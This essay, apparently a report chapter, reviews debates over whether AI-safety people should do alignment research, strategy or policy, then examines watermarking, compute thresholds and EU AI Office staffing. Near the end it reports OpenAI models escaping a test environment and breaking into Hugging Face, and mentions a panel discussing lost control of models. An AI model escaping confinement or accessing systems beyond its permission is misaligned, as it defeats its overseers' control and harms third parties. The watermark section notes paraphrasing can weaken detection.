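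## Career advice from 2017 to 2022: research or strategy

People starting their careers faced a choice similar to MIRI's. Between 2017 and 2022, many of them got advice from posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The advice changed direction several times, and two writers later withdrew theirs.

### A rare aptitude

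In a September 2017 post, Carrick Flynn told people who wanted to work on AI strategy or policy that the field could not yet use most of them, however talented they were. He had recruited staff for FHI for more than a year and managed its AI strategy programme.

He thought the questions on which strategy depended were too vague and tangled together for ordinary research. Someone first had to do what he called disentanglement research, which means working out the concepts, questions and methods in an area that has no settled ones. In an example from Ben Garfinkel, AI might improve gradually, as industrial technology did, jump suddenly from roughly its present level to far beyond humans, or do something in between. People who expected different paths struggled to explain their views to one another because terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what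 people can) were vague. With a good list of scenarios, a researcher could say that a policy would help in two but not in a third. Other people could then study these narrower questions, and policy recommendations would follow.

Flynn had tried such work himself and failed, and had watched people he considered much smarter struggle with it. He came to see it as a separate aptitude, like one for languages, that did not necessarily come with other talents or expertise. He thought anyone could recognise good finished work, such as Nick Bostrom's, but the only good sign that people could do it was that they had already done it. His best advice on how to begin was to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

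Flynn thought most policy work would have to wait until the disentanglers made progress. Nobody knew whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or hold developers strictly liable for accidents, and it is hard to get a law reversed soon after lobbying for it. He saw only three or four recommendations that were already safe to make, including funding safety research and avoiding an arms race. He therefore told most readers to study, seek influential positions (especially in the US federal government), and be ready to act at short notice. Experienced managers and administrators could help immediately, since FHI alone had four such posts to fill.

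He also wanted some specialists immediately, in subjects such as Chinese politics, international relations, law, economics and forecasting, but he did not list alignment research. His example of a good disentangler was a philosopher, and when a reader asked which existing disciplines came closest, a reply suggested analytic philosophy, Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear security and Ronald Coase's work in economics. If Flynn was right that the aptitude is separate from other talents, a funder who moved the best alignment researchers into strategy would lose their research and have little reason to expect good strategy from them.

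Readers found the advice hard to act on. One searched the websites of MIRI and FHI for the word "disentanglement", found nothing and asked for three examples. Another said the post had both alerted them to the problem and discouraged them from helping. This reader suggested that Bostrom design a short essay test. The suggestion was a fair inference from Flynn's claims, because if good work is easy to recognise, a page or two might be enough to find people who could do it.

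Two commenters had deeper objections. One, who knew the medical establishment well, wrote that ten clever effective altruists theorising about it would "hallucinate some nonsense" that someone with years of experience could refute in minutes. AI strategy also depends on complex organisations, namely governments and companies, so the commenter expected experience inside them to be worth more than sorting out concepts. The other commenter, who had inside knowledge of Washington, objected to waiting. China had just published a national AI strategy, and American think tanks were hiring. The commenter argued that if careful people held back, less careful ones would write the policies and gain influence by going first.

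Flynn's post now opens with "No longer endorsed" and no explanation, so it is unclear which part he gave up. A reader had asked him for an update after three years. The objection to waiting has held up better than the advice to wait. When MIRI turned to policy in 2023, the strategic questions were still open, but public attention had created an opportunity that didn't depend on disentangling them first.

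### Research or executive judgement

In 2019 Rozendal and colleagues extended Flynn's diagnosis into a general model of how a field matures. In their model, research on values, strategy and tactics each produces value along an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the questions a level above are unsettled and someone has to do the disentangling. It speeds up as each finding raises new questions, then slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. They argued that extra effort should go to the highest level where new information would still make a large difference. For existential risks, which threaten human extinction or something comparable, they thought this level was strategy. They asked donors to fund new strategy organisations, and asked researchers to write up their informal views.

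Rozendal and colleagues also considered strategy research safer than action, because its recommendations are general and there are more chances to correct them before anyone acts. That argument depends on having time. They accepted that the case for acting on one's best guess is stronger if human-level AI is likely to arrive sooner, but they were very unsure of the date and reluctant to act as if it were near.

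They reported that Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, held a different view. He also started from uncertainty, but he thought it was too great for people to identify the most valuable problem. He advised newcomers to get a general sense of the research in the field instead.

A commenter called Max agreed that the uncertainty was large but doubted that more research of this kind would reduce it much. Max expected useful work to look more like executives debating their company's strategy than like Newton developing his mechanics. Max thought it was worthwhile to help Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, divide its budget, but much less worthwhile for outside researchers to study from their desks how to divide resources among the risks. Max also thought that researchers had already found nearly all the major considerations that this method could reliably find,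 and invited the authors to prove otherwise within a few years.

The reply was that good company strategy also draws on a lot of research, and that executives can tell from profits whether their strategy works, while people trying to prevent extinction have no such measure. This is true, but without that measure, desk research is as hard to check as an executive's judgement. If Max was right, the person best placed to plan is whoever controls the budget. That person needs to follow what specialists say, but would gain little from a top researcher leaving the laboratory to write strategy papers without a specific audience.

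### What governance researchers assumed about alignment

Also in 2019, Wei Dai described a case in which planners seemed to lack technical information. He had seen a small sample of unpublished documents by people working on AI governance, who all seemed to assume that developers could make AGI both safe and competitive by spending a reasonable amount on safety. The main task for governments and companies would then be to stop rivals from skimping on safety to get ahead. But technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible amount of spending would be enough. In that case the world would at some point have to agree to stop, limit or slow the development or use of AI, which is a much harder agreement to reach.

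One reader said this matched their impression of governance researchers who did little technical work, except for Bostrom. The gap supports Ben Pace's side of the 2018 exchange, since different beliefs about alignment led two groups to plan for different treaties.

Wei Dai doubted that it would be enough for technical researchers to tell governance researchers how hard the problem looked. He knew of someone who had left a safety organisation partly because they had concluded that safe, competitive AI was too difficult. Another researcher had told him privately that they had little idea how their work would contribute to that goal, and as far as he knew had never said so publicly. Most technical researchers did not think it was their job to gather evidence of how hard the problem was, and he expected governance researchers to dismiss the few who spoke up as outliers. He suggested a private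 forum where people could speak more frankly.

Another commenter was less sure that governance researchers were planning for the wrong case. They put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance of extreme global cooperation at about 5%. They wanted more people to work on the harder case, but were happy for a good share of governance researchers to work on likelier, less extreme cases, partly to build credibility. Neither remedy required a leading alignment researcher to change careers. The information already existed, but it was hard to get people to share it and to get others to believe it.

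### Technical study for people in policy

In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, published on 30 June 2022, tlevin urged most effective altruists early in their careers to try technical research for a few months. tlevin estimated that only 100 to 200 people did it full time. tlevin argued that people usually can't tell whether they would excel at something until they try, and that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, so it made sense to start with the career that would do the most good if they excelled at it. tlevin thought this was technical research, because other work on AI would achieve its purpose only if researchers eventually solved the technical problem.

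Aaron Scher, who later joined MIRI's governance team, wrote an appendix on how to try the work. The first step was to spend at least six hours on an open problem about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. He wrote that anyone who found those hours among the worst of their week might not be suited to it.

According to tlevin, people heading for policy had another reason to try it. They would get a better sense of when new AI abilities might arrive, whom to listen to, and which safety research was useful and which only looked useful. tlevin thought a few months of study followed by a few hours a week would be enough.

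Locke_USA, who had worked in policy for more than three years, replied that this would take too much of most policy staff's time. Locke_USA already had more than three times as much important reading each week as they had time for. They had never needed to judge which safety research was useful, and if they had, they would have asked three to five people they trusted instead of studying for months. They thought perhaps a quarter of AI policy people should spend significant time on technical safety, preferably after their work had shown a need for it. They added that a few months of private study would not help anyone get a policy job and might leave an odd gap on a CV.

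tlevin revised the post, leaving the old wording visible but crossed out. "Most" early-career people became "the plurality", and the "fairly deep" familiarity that the post had recommended became "basic". But tlevin kept to one point, which was that policy staff who ask trusted people must still be able to assess those people's judgement.

That point is hard to dispute, and Locke_USA's experience does not refute it, because their policy work had not been about safety research, where the skill would matter most. Locke_USA also wanted some technically literate staff for policy work on safety research. The two disagreed mainly about how many people needed the knowledge and when they should acquire it. Collins and Evans would probably have preferred asking specialists, as Locke_USA did, to months of solitary study.

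Locke_USA also put the number of people doing good applied policy work in the low dozens, and doubted that someone who could do either job should become the 200th technical researcher when they could be the 25th person in policy. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly returns diminish and how much each field matters. If each newcomer adds value in inverse proportion to the number of people already in the field, and the two fields matter equally, the 25th person in policy adds eight times as much as the 200th researcher. Locke_USA accepted that the true number in policy might be nearer 75, which would reduce the advantage to less than three times. Elsewhere in the post, tlevin had considered the possibility that technical research was more than ten times as valuable as policy. If so, technical research would be the better choice whether policy had 25 people or 75.

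People disagreed about what would happen once researchers had solved alignment. tlevin described a speaker with views like MIRI's, who expected the leading companies to gladly adopt a proven solution because they did not want to die. Locke_USA pointed out that safety measures for nuclear weapons had existed for decades before the people in charge adopted them. A government might also take over the technology during an international crisis and be unwilling to lose time to safety measures, or suspect that an outsider's solution was sabotage. Someone who had studied only alignment could easily miss these possibilities.

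In May 2023 tlevin withdrew the post's conclusion. Governance now seemed more tractable to tlevin, and alignment research less so. tlevin thought most effective altruists early in their careers should try to contribute to governance, unless they had outstanding talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. tlevin had already been planning a career in governance in 2022.

### The proposal to buy time

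By November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez thought that many technical people should be "buying time", meaning work that delays advanced AI and makes AI companies more careful. Their examples were meetings with researchers at the companies, tests that show when a model is dangerous, and papers that demonstrate theoretical worries in real systems. Until a few months earlier, they had nearly always encouraged technical people to work on the central problems of alignment.

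They estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and 20% on buying time, and proposed an even split, though their summary gives a range of 40–60% for buying time. They also wanted the share of people working on buying time to rise from 10% to about 30% among those who recruited and organised others.

A year's delay would give every alignment researcher another year to work. A year gained shortly before AGI arrived would be more valuable than one gained earlier, because there would be more researchers, who would know more and might have AI assistants. The three authors thought that a year of research with such assistants might plausibly be worth five to ten years of research at the time they wrote. They also believed that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher working to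 delay AGI would give the best researchers more time, while the best should stay in research.

Larsen and colleagues, unlike MIRI in 2024, wanted exceptional researchers to stay in research. They thought that six to twelve months of trying often showed whether someone had a reasonable chance, but conceded that it was extremely hard to tell who among the top tenth of junior researchers would be exceptional. A policy of moving everyone else out of research would therefore probably have moved some people who would have become exceptional researchers.

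They had also roughly estimated that one hour of a researcher's time would produce between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They were still revising the calculation and had not published it, so readers had to do their own.

### A hundred times better

Akash Wasil also posted the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). A commenter called Linch partly agreed but had doubts because of a quick estimate that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to advance AI. To Linch, buying time therefore looked 100 times less efficient than research on average, and someone should switch only if they were about 100 times better at it.

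If 300 equally productive researchers gain an extra 1.2 days (1/300 of a year), they can do one more person-year of work between them. So a researcher who spends a year buying time has to delay AI by 1.2 days to make up for the research they gave up. Suppose they only cancel out the work of one AI developer for that year. With 30,000 developers, AI slows by one part in 30,000, which delays it by about 18 minutes, a hundredth of the delay needed.

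Emrik, another commenter, argued that the number of developers is irrelevant. Total alignment work is *N* × *w* × *t*, where *N* is the number of researchers, *w* is each one's rate of work and *t* is the time they have left. Raising *t* by 0.3% therefore adds as much work as raising *w* by 0.3%, however many developers there are. This is correct for the delay the person needs to achieve, because the 1.2 days depend only on the number of researchers, 300.

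Linch replied that AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap alignment method but would resist anyone who asked them to hold off building AGI. Linch added that the more people had a stake in building it, the harder they would be to persuade. Emrik agreed, but said that in a larger field a good argument can also reach more people and regulation has more to act on.

The factor of 100 thus depends mostly on the assumption that one person can offset only one developer, and only while they keep working. Someone who persuaded ten developers to quit each year, each with ten years of work ahead of them, would make up for the factor of 100. A test that made every leading AI company wait a month would justify about 25 person-years of work on the test. If only one company waited, the delay to AGI could be much shorter than a month, or zero.

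The headcounts were also uncertain. Max Clarke suggested that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 advancing AI. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but the other 270, less productive alignment researchers would be free to influence those 3,000 developers, about 11 each. Clarke called their ability to do so a very big "if". *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a later post, again counted 300 safety researchers but compared them with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, a ratio of about 300 to 1. It also compared about 7 people on OpenAI's alignment team with about 400 at the company, or 57 to 1. The post used the imbalance to call for a much larger research effort, the opposite of what Larsen and colleagues proposed.

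Linch's estimate also assumes that all researchers are equally productive, which Larsen and colleagues denied. Suppose that ten of the 300 are each 100 times as productive as any of the other 290.

| Who moves | Share of alignment work lost | Delay needed per year of work | Multiple of offsetting one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if all 300 are equal | 0.33% | 1.2 days | 100 |
| One of the 290 | 0.08% | 7 hours | 23 |
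| One of the top ten | 7.8% | 28 days | 2,300 |

On these figures, the case for moving an ordinary researcher is more than four times as strong as Linch's estimate implied, while a star would have to delay AI by a month for every year spent on it. If time gained at the end is worth five times as much as time now, the multiple for the ordinary researcher falls to about five, which is a plausible target for someone with the right skills. But the calculation counts a failed attempt as zero, and several commenters thought failure could be much worse.

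### Who could do it without making things worse

The sharpest criticism came from habryka, who considered buying time one of the best uses of their own time but thought the world would be a lot worse if more people followed the advice. habryka argued that telling people how powerful AI will become makes many of them want to help build it. Campaigners are also tempted to exaggerate or lie for influence, and researchers had already distorted arguments about alignment to fit them into machine-learning papers. habryka expected most attempts to do harm, especially those by people who were not among the best at thinking about AI. If that is right, buying time needs some of the people Larsen and colleagues wanted to keep in research, and research would lose much more than their plan allowed for.

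Skill at thinking about AI might not be enough either, as Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes showed four months later.

Jan Kulveit's doubts were about knowledge of government and strategy. The post read to him as though its authors had reinvented AI governance under another name without learning what people in that field already understood. They had acknowledged that they had less experience of the governance community. He thought the most valuable people understood both the technical and the strategic problem, and that an influx of people who understood neither could easily do harm.

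Another commenter, Mau, gave antitrust law as an example of something a technical researcher might not know about. Larsen and colleagues wanted AI companies to coordinate on safety, but some forms of coordination between competitors could break that law. Possible solutions might be to change the law, change how governments enforce it, or work through a standards body. Mau recommended at least ten hours of reading and ten of conversation for anyone who wanted to contribute to governance. habryka had warned against spending long on the existing papers, because many of them were political advocacy presented as research, but agreed that ten hours was worthwhile. After twenty hours, someone might know that antitrust law is a problem but would still need a lawyer to say which agreements are legal.

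Staying in research also carried risk. RobertM noted that many advances in AI's abilities had come from projects that began as alignment work, and gave OpenAI as an example.

Some of the disagreement was about what counted as buying time. One commenter argued that testing models for danger, which Larsen and colleagues counted as buying time, was mainly a kind of technical alignment research. Another estimated that close to half of the alignment community was already buying time under Larsen and colleagues' broad definition, which would mean that the even split they wanted had nearly been reached. That commenter also noticed that the skills listed for buying time, such as designing experiments and building on other people's ideas, were largely those of a good experimental machine learning researcher.

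*Techies Wanted*, a later piece of career advice, told people with technical training that they could help governance by designing the measures, benchmarks and test environments that others use to judge AI models. People who do this can influence policy without giving up technical work. The piece also said that many other routes into policy were open to technical people.

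## Laws that depend on technical tools

Governments have begun to write laws that rely on tests and measures of this kind, sometimes before anyone has built them. Legislators may know that a tool is missing and go ahead anyway, because they want to act quickly or expect researchers to build it in time. A law that requires something impossible is therefore not conclusive evidence that planning goes wrong without technical knowledge.

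### What five policy documents assumed

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared five policy documents with what machine-learning research could deliver. One was the EU's AI Act, which member states approved in May 2024. The two American documents were the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles from 2022, and Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden gave federal agencies and AI companies a long list of duties in October 2023. The two Chinese ones were the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other generated content.

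The team identified technical requirements on data, computing power, models and output, and compared each with the published research. It found gaps in all four areas.

| Area | Example of a requirement | What research could offer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | EU: data for high-risk systems should have suitable statistical properties, with attention to bias | No agreed definition of fairness against which to measure bias |
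| Computing power | US: companies must report plans to train very powerful models | No way to verify whether someone is training a large model |
| Models | EU: providers must test the riskiest models by standardised, up-to-date methods | No tests at all for many risks, and doubts about what existing tests measure |
| Output | China: recommendation services must stop "negative information" from spreading | Imperfect ways to give a model set values, which users could get round |

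These are chosen examples, so they don't show what share of the requirements could not be met. They don't show a law failing either, since hardly any of the AI Act applied yet. Better technical knowledge would not have closed every gap. People disagree about what is fair, so legislators with engineering expertise would have had the same trouble defining it.

A law can sometimes reasonably demand something that nobody can yet do. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, though no carmaker knew how. The regulator and Congress later postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters from 1975. Reuel and colleagues partly hope for something similar, since they call on researchers to build the missing tools.

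The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include the rule on data in the table, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission originally proposed tying the delay to whether technical standards and testing bodies were ready. So the rules had been due before the standards were finished. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises reporting by the *New York Times* that fears about competitiveness also slowed the Act down.

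The position paper's clearest example of harm from ignorance is the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of a piece of its flight-control software, so they classed it as low-risk and did not examine it more closely. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Reuel and colleagues note that limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software. The agency employed plenty of aviation engineers, but they lacked Boeing's knowledge of this particular system. A regulator of AI companies is in much the same position, and hiring excellent researchers will help only if they can also examine the companies' models and records.

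The team found little evidence about how prepared governments were on talent. It relied mainly on a 2017 survey, in which less than 1% of new American AI PhDs went into government, more than 65% into industry and more than 25% into academia. The figures are old, and a small share might still be enough if governments needed only a few AI PhDs. Governments can also outsource work, but few independent organisations could test a model for dangerous abilities, and the bodies that write technical standards draw most of their experts from the industry the standards will bind. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) warned that public bodies unable to check technical claims can lose much of their influence over decisions to others.

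### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal in generated content that people can't perceive but a detector program can find. Biden's order directed agencies to identify existing ways of labelling and detecting such content and to support developing better ones. The AI Act makes marking compulsory. As the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains, chatbots have been required since 2 August 2026 to tell users that they are not human, deepfakes need a visible label, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks.

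In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a well-known method of marking text by biasing the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from several likely candidates. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so a reader doesn't notice the bias. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green tokens. About half the tokens in ordinary text will be green, and marked text will contain more.

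In a 200-token passage written by a person, the detector should find about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million passages. But if someone uses another program to reword the passage, the count might drop to 120, and about one human-written passage in 350 scores that high. A website that treated 120 as proof would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human-written posts. Short texts are hard to judge even when nobody has reworded them. A count of 14 green tokens out of 20 is the same proportion as 140 out of 200, but chance produces a count at least that high about once in 17 times.

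Watermarks for images and sound are hidden in the pixels or the waveform, which usually have more room for a signal than text does. Companies also attach signed records of a file's origin, which are easy to read but are lost when someone takes a screenshot. People who download an open model and run it themselves can usually switch off either kind of mark. Reuel and colleagues found that detecting AI content without a watermark was difficult in every medium, so the absence of a mark does not show that a person made something. In their later catalogue of open problems, they also thought it unclear whether watermarking would achieve what policymakers wanted or survive improvements in AI.

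Companies were still working to comply when the duty began. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that OpenAI combined signed records with Google's SynthID watermark and had extended them to audio, but would add text only as standards matured. OpenAI was one of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to carry machine-readable marks. The fine for ignoring the duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

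Legislators probably knew that marking tools were imperfect but wanted an early answer to deepfakes. The AI Act requires marks to be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", which suggests that its drafters did not think the problem was solved. The American order called for research before standards. A duty to mark content will usefully label what ordinary users make with mainstream products, but it will rarely catch someone determined to deceive. A planner needs to know this before promising voters that watermarks will protect an election, but could learn it from a specialist in an afternoon.

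### Thresholds of training compute

Legislators chose to define which models count as the most powerful by training compute, the total number of operations that computers carry out to train a model. Biden's order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. Above that, the Commission presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), and report serious incidents.

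As a rule of thumb, the total number of operations used to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. This would take about three months on roughly 30,000 of the chips that leading companies used in 2023.

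No one had found that models become dangerous at either figure. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest public model when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The American threshold was about five times higher, so companies would start reporting with the next generation of models. The European threshold was low enough to include GPT-4. Counting operations has practical advantages for legislators. A company knows roughly how many it will need before it starts, nobody has to agree first on what counts as dangerous, and small developers can tell that the law isn't meant for them.

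However, the number of training operations is an incomplete measure of what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, giving it abilities that took far more computation to create. And a model can do better by computing for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total.

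The position paper raised the separate problem that nobody could check the count. Proposed remedies included chips that limit or report the computations they perform. Two years later, in November 2026, three European organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell were still complaining about this in a letter to EU leaders, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They wrote that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the ones on compute.

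The people who drafted the AI Act seem to have understood that the compute threshold was a stand-in for risk. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold is not risky, and the Commission can classify a model below it as risky or change the threshold. Its main fault is that it becomes outdated, because research moves faster than legislation. Technical staff who keep adjusting it can limit the damage. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher interviewed in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, gave compute thresholds as an example of a rule that needs people who know in detail how companies train models.

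President Trump revoked Biden's order for political reasons on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the 10²⁶ threshold from federal policy before it had become very outdated. State laws still use it. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to such definitions every year from 2027. New York enacted a law with the same threshold in December 2025.

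### Specialists who support policy

Someone has to build watermark detectors and chips that can report their workload, which falls outside both alignment research and policymaking. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a post for people choosing careers, argued that many of its intended readers overlooked this work. One expert estimated that only about 8 to 15 people were then doing it full time with large-scale risks from AI in mind.

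The post's main examples were tools for enforcement. A device on a data centre's network switches might identify unusually large training runs, so that a regulator could leave everyone else alone. A counter on each chip could show how much computation an organisation was using. Specialists in heat and electromagnetism might work out how to find hidden data centres. Governments would accept such equipment only if it were cheap, hard to tamper with and unable to leak companies' secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses a wide range of equipment to check that states comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

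The list, written a year before Biden's order, also included securing models against theft, forecasting AI's abilities and turning safety methods into written standards. Forecasters were to help set the thresholds for regulation and estimate how much efficiency a developer would lose by spreading its training over several sites to avoid detection. MIRI's technical governance team, set up in 2024, does broadly similar work.

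The field now has a research agenda in the catalogue by Reuel and 32 colleagues. It arranges problems in a grid whose columns are data, computing power, models and deployment. Most of the rows are things a regulator might want to do, such as assess a system, get access to it, verify a claim about it or keep it secure. A guide at the front directs readers to problems by background: machine-learning theory, applied machine learning, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware, software, and mathematics and statistics.

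A cryptographer who designs a way to verify training data, or an engineer who makes chips harder to tamper with, probably would not have spent the year on alignment research otherwise. Model testing takes the most away from alignment research, because the same people could do either job.

Specialists can do this work without deciding the policy, because weighing a proposal's benefits against its risks is a political choice. Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether the proposals their tools would serve are desirable, and they point out that some of them conflict. Wide access to a model helps outside researchers examine it but makes it harder to keep secure. Chips that report their workload could reveal dangerous training, but a government could also use them to spy on people doing legitimate work.

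The 2022 post comes closest to planning when it recommends that technical people become grant-makers or managers, because they can judge proposals and candidates in their own subject better than a layman can. Those decisions are still about which tools to build, though. Specialists could give much of the advice part-time, when called on, while mostly doing other work. Reuel and colleagues similarly list advisory panels, standards committees and answers to government consultations as things a researcher can do without leaving a university. They acknowledge that the full-time jobs usually pay much less than industry, and that the extra duties can slow an academic's path to tenure.

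### Scientists as drafters and advisers in Europe

The EU has used leading scientists in roughly this way. The AI Act states in broad terms the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and many other products. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that spells out these duties. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the law.

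Four working groups handled the drafting. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies' internal risk management, and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. After three rounds of drafts, 13 experts delivered the final text in July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). By mid-September, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not Meta.

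By then elected politicians had decided who would have duties and what the fines would be. The scientists worked out what a company should do to meet those duties, which is the technical phase in Collins and Evans's division. Even in that phase, they worked with a lawyer and a politician.

Part-time service takes less time from research than a change of career, but the demands on a famous scientist add up. Besides working on the code, Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its expert advisers come from more than 30 countries and international organisations and give only technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy. Bengio also sits on the EU's 60-member scientific panel on AI with Markus Anderljung and Nicolas Moës, who co-wrote the catalogue of open problems with him.

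The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can warn the office of systemic risks, and it advises on which models to classify as risky and how to test them. The Commission says that most members work in academia. The panel includes biosecurity specialists and law professors as well as computer scientists. Members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, and may not work for a company that provides general-purpose models or hold a contract with one.

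Officials still make the decisions. If a third of its members agree, the scientific panel can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a company, but the office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The panel should have started in August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, but the Commission was still recruiting members then, with applications open until mid-September (DLA Piper, 2025). The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, and they first met shortly before the office gained its enforcement powers that August. In October they held a special meeting to discuss cases in which developers had lost control of models, whether models were becoming harder to monitor, and self-improving AI.

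The post of lead scientific adviser took even longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024. The following May, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the post was still empty despite dozens of applicants. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had chosen Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems and also sits on the panel.

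### Staff and powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model using its own staff or outside experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. To use these powers, the office needs lawyers to send the demands and technical staff to judge the answers.

Hiring them has been slow. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). That December, Voss counted about 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). The office passed 140 only in 2026. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that more than 40 of its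 staff worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A few days before the new powers began, Stan put the unit at 36 (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had a combined 71 people, with about 40 more posts to come during 2027. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported an expansion by 38 people, probably the same posts. Filling them would bring the two units to about 110 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in those units. Pour Demain, an organisation that campaigns for stronger enforcement, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.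 Voss and Pour Demain both favour a strong regulator, and their figures aren't based on experience, since no government had done this job before.

The office has at least started to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and by November it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. Checking the companies' answers is harder. Christoph judged the office badly under-resourced for its task, and thought that independent evaluators able to assess the most advanced models were even scarcer.

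Enforcement in the member states was further behind. National authorities enforce the marking rules for many AI systems. Each country was due to tell the Commission by August 2025 which authority would act as its contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

Officials in Brussels seem to have recognized the need for technical staff. The office recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two rounds of hiring, but limited money and strict rules made it hard to attract more. Euronews (2024) reported that when the Commission planned the office in early 2024, it counted on no additional financing in the EU's budget up to 2027. Transformer found advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, when leading AI companies often paid technical staff more than $1 million. Applications took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must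 be EU citizens, and the Commission also tries to balance nationalities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had more freedom over pay and nationality, grew much faster.

The scientific panel partly avoids this problem, because up to a fifth of its members may come from outside the EU and its close partners, and ten of the 60 do. But part-time advisers cannot replace staff who read companies' documents every day. The office needs dozens of competent specialists in testing and security, most of whom would not need to be leading researchers. Moving a few leading researchers into strategy would not fill those jobs.

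The Act generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model, and this weakness does look like a failure of understanding. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post. Enforcement powers were still days from taking effect, but more staff and an earlier start might not have helped much because of the exemption. Uuk relays the view that the exemption made it unclear whether the Act covered the break-in.

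The exemption reasonably aimed to keep product rules from burdening research. It also fits the assumption that AI can harm the public only once it is on sale. Alignment researchers had worried for more than twenty years about AI escaping confinement, and anyone who followed their field would have known to ask what happens if a test goes wrong.

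## Britain's AI Security Institute: hiring researchers into government

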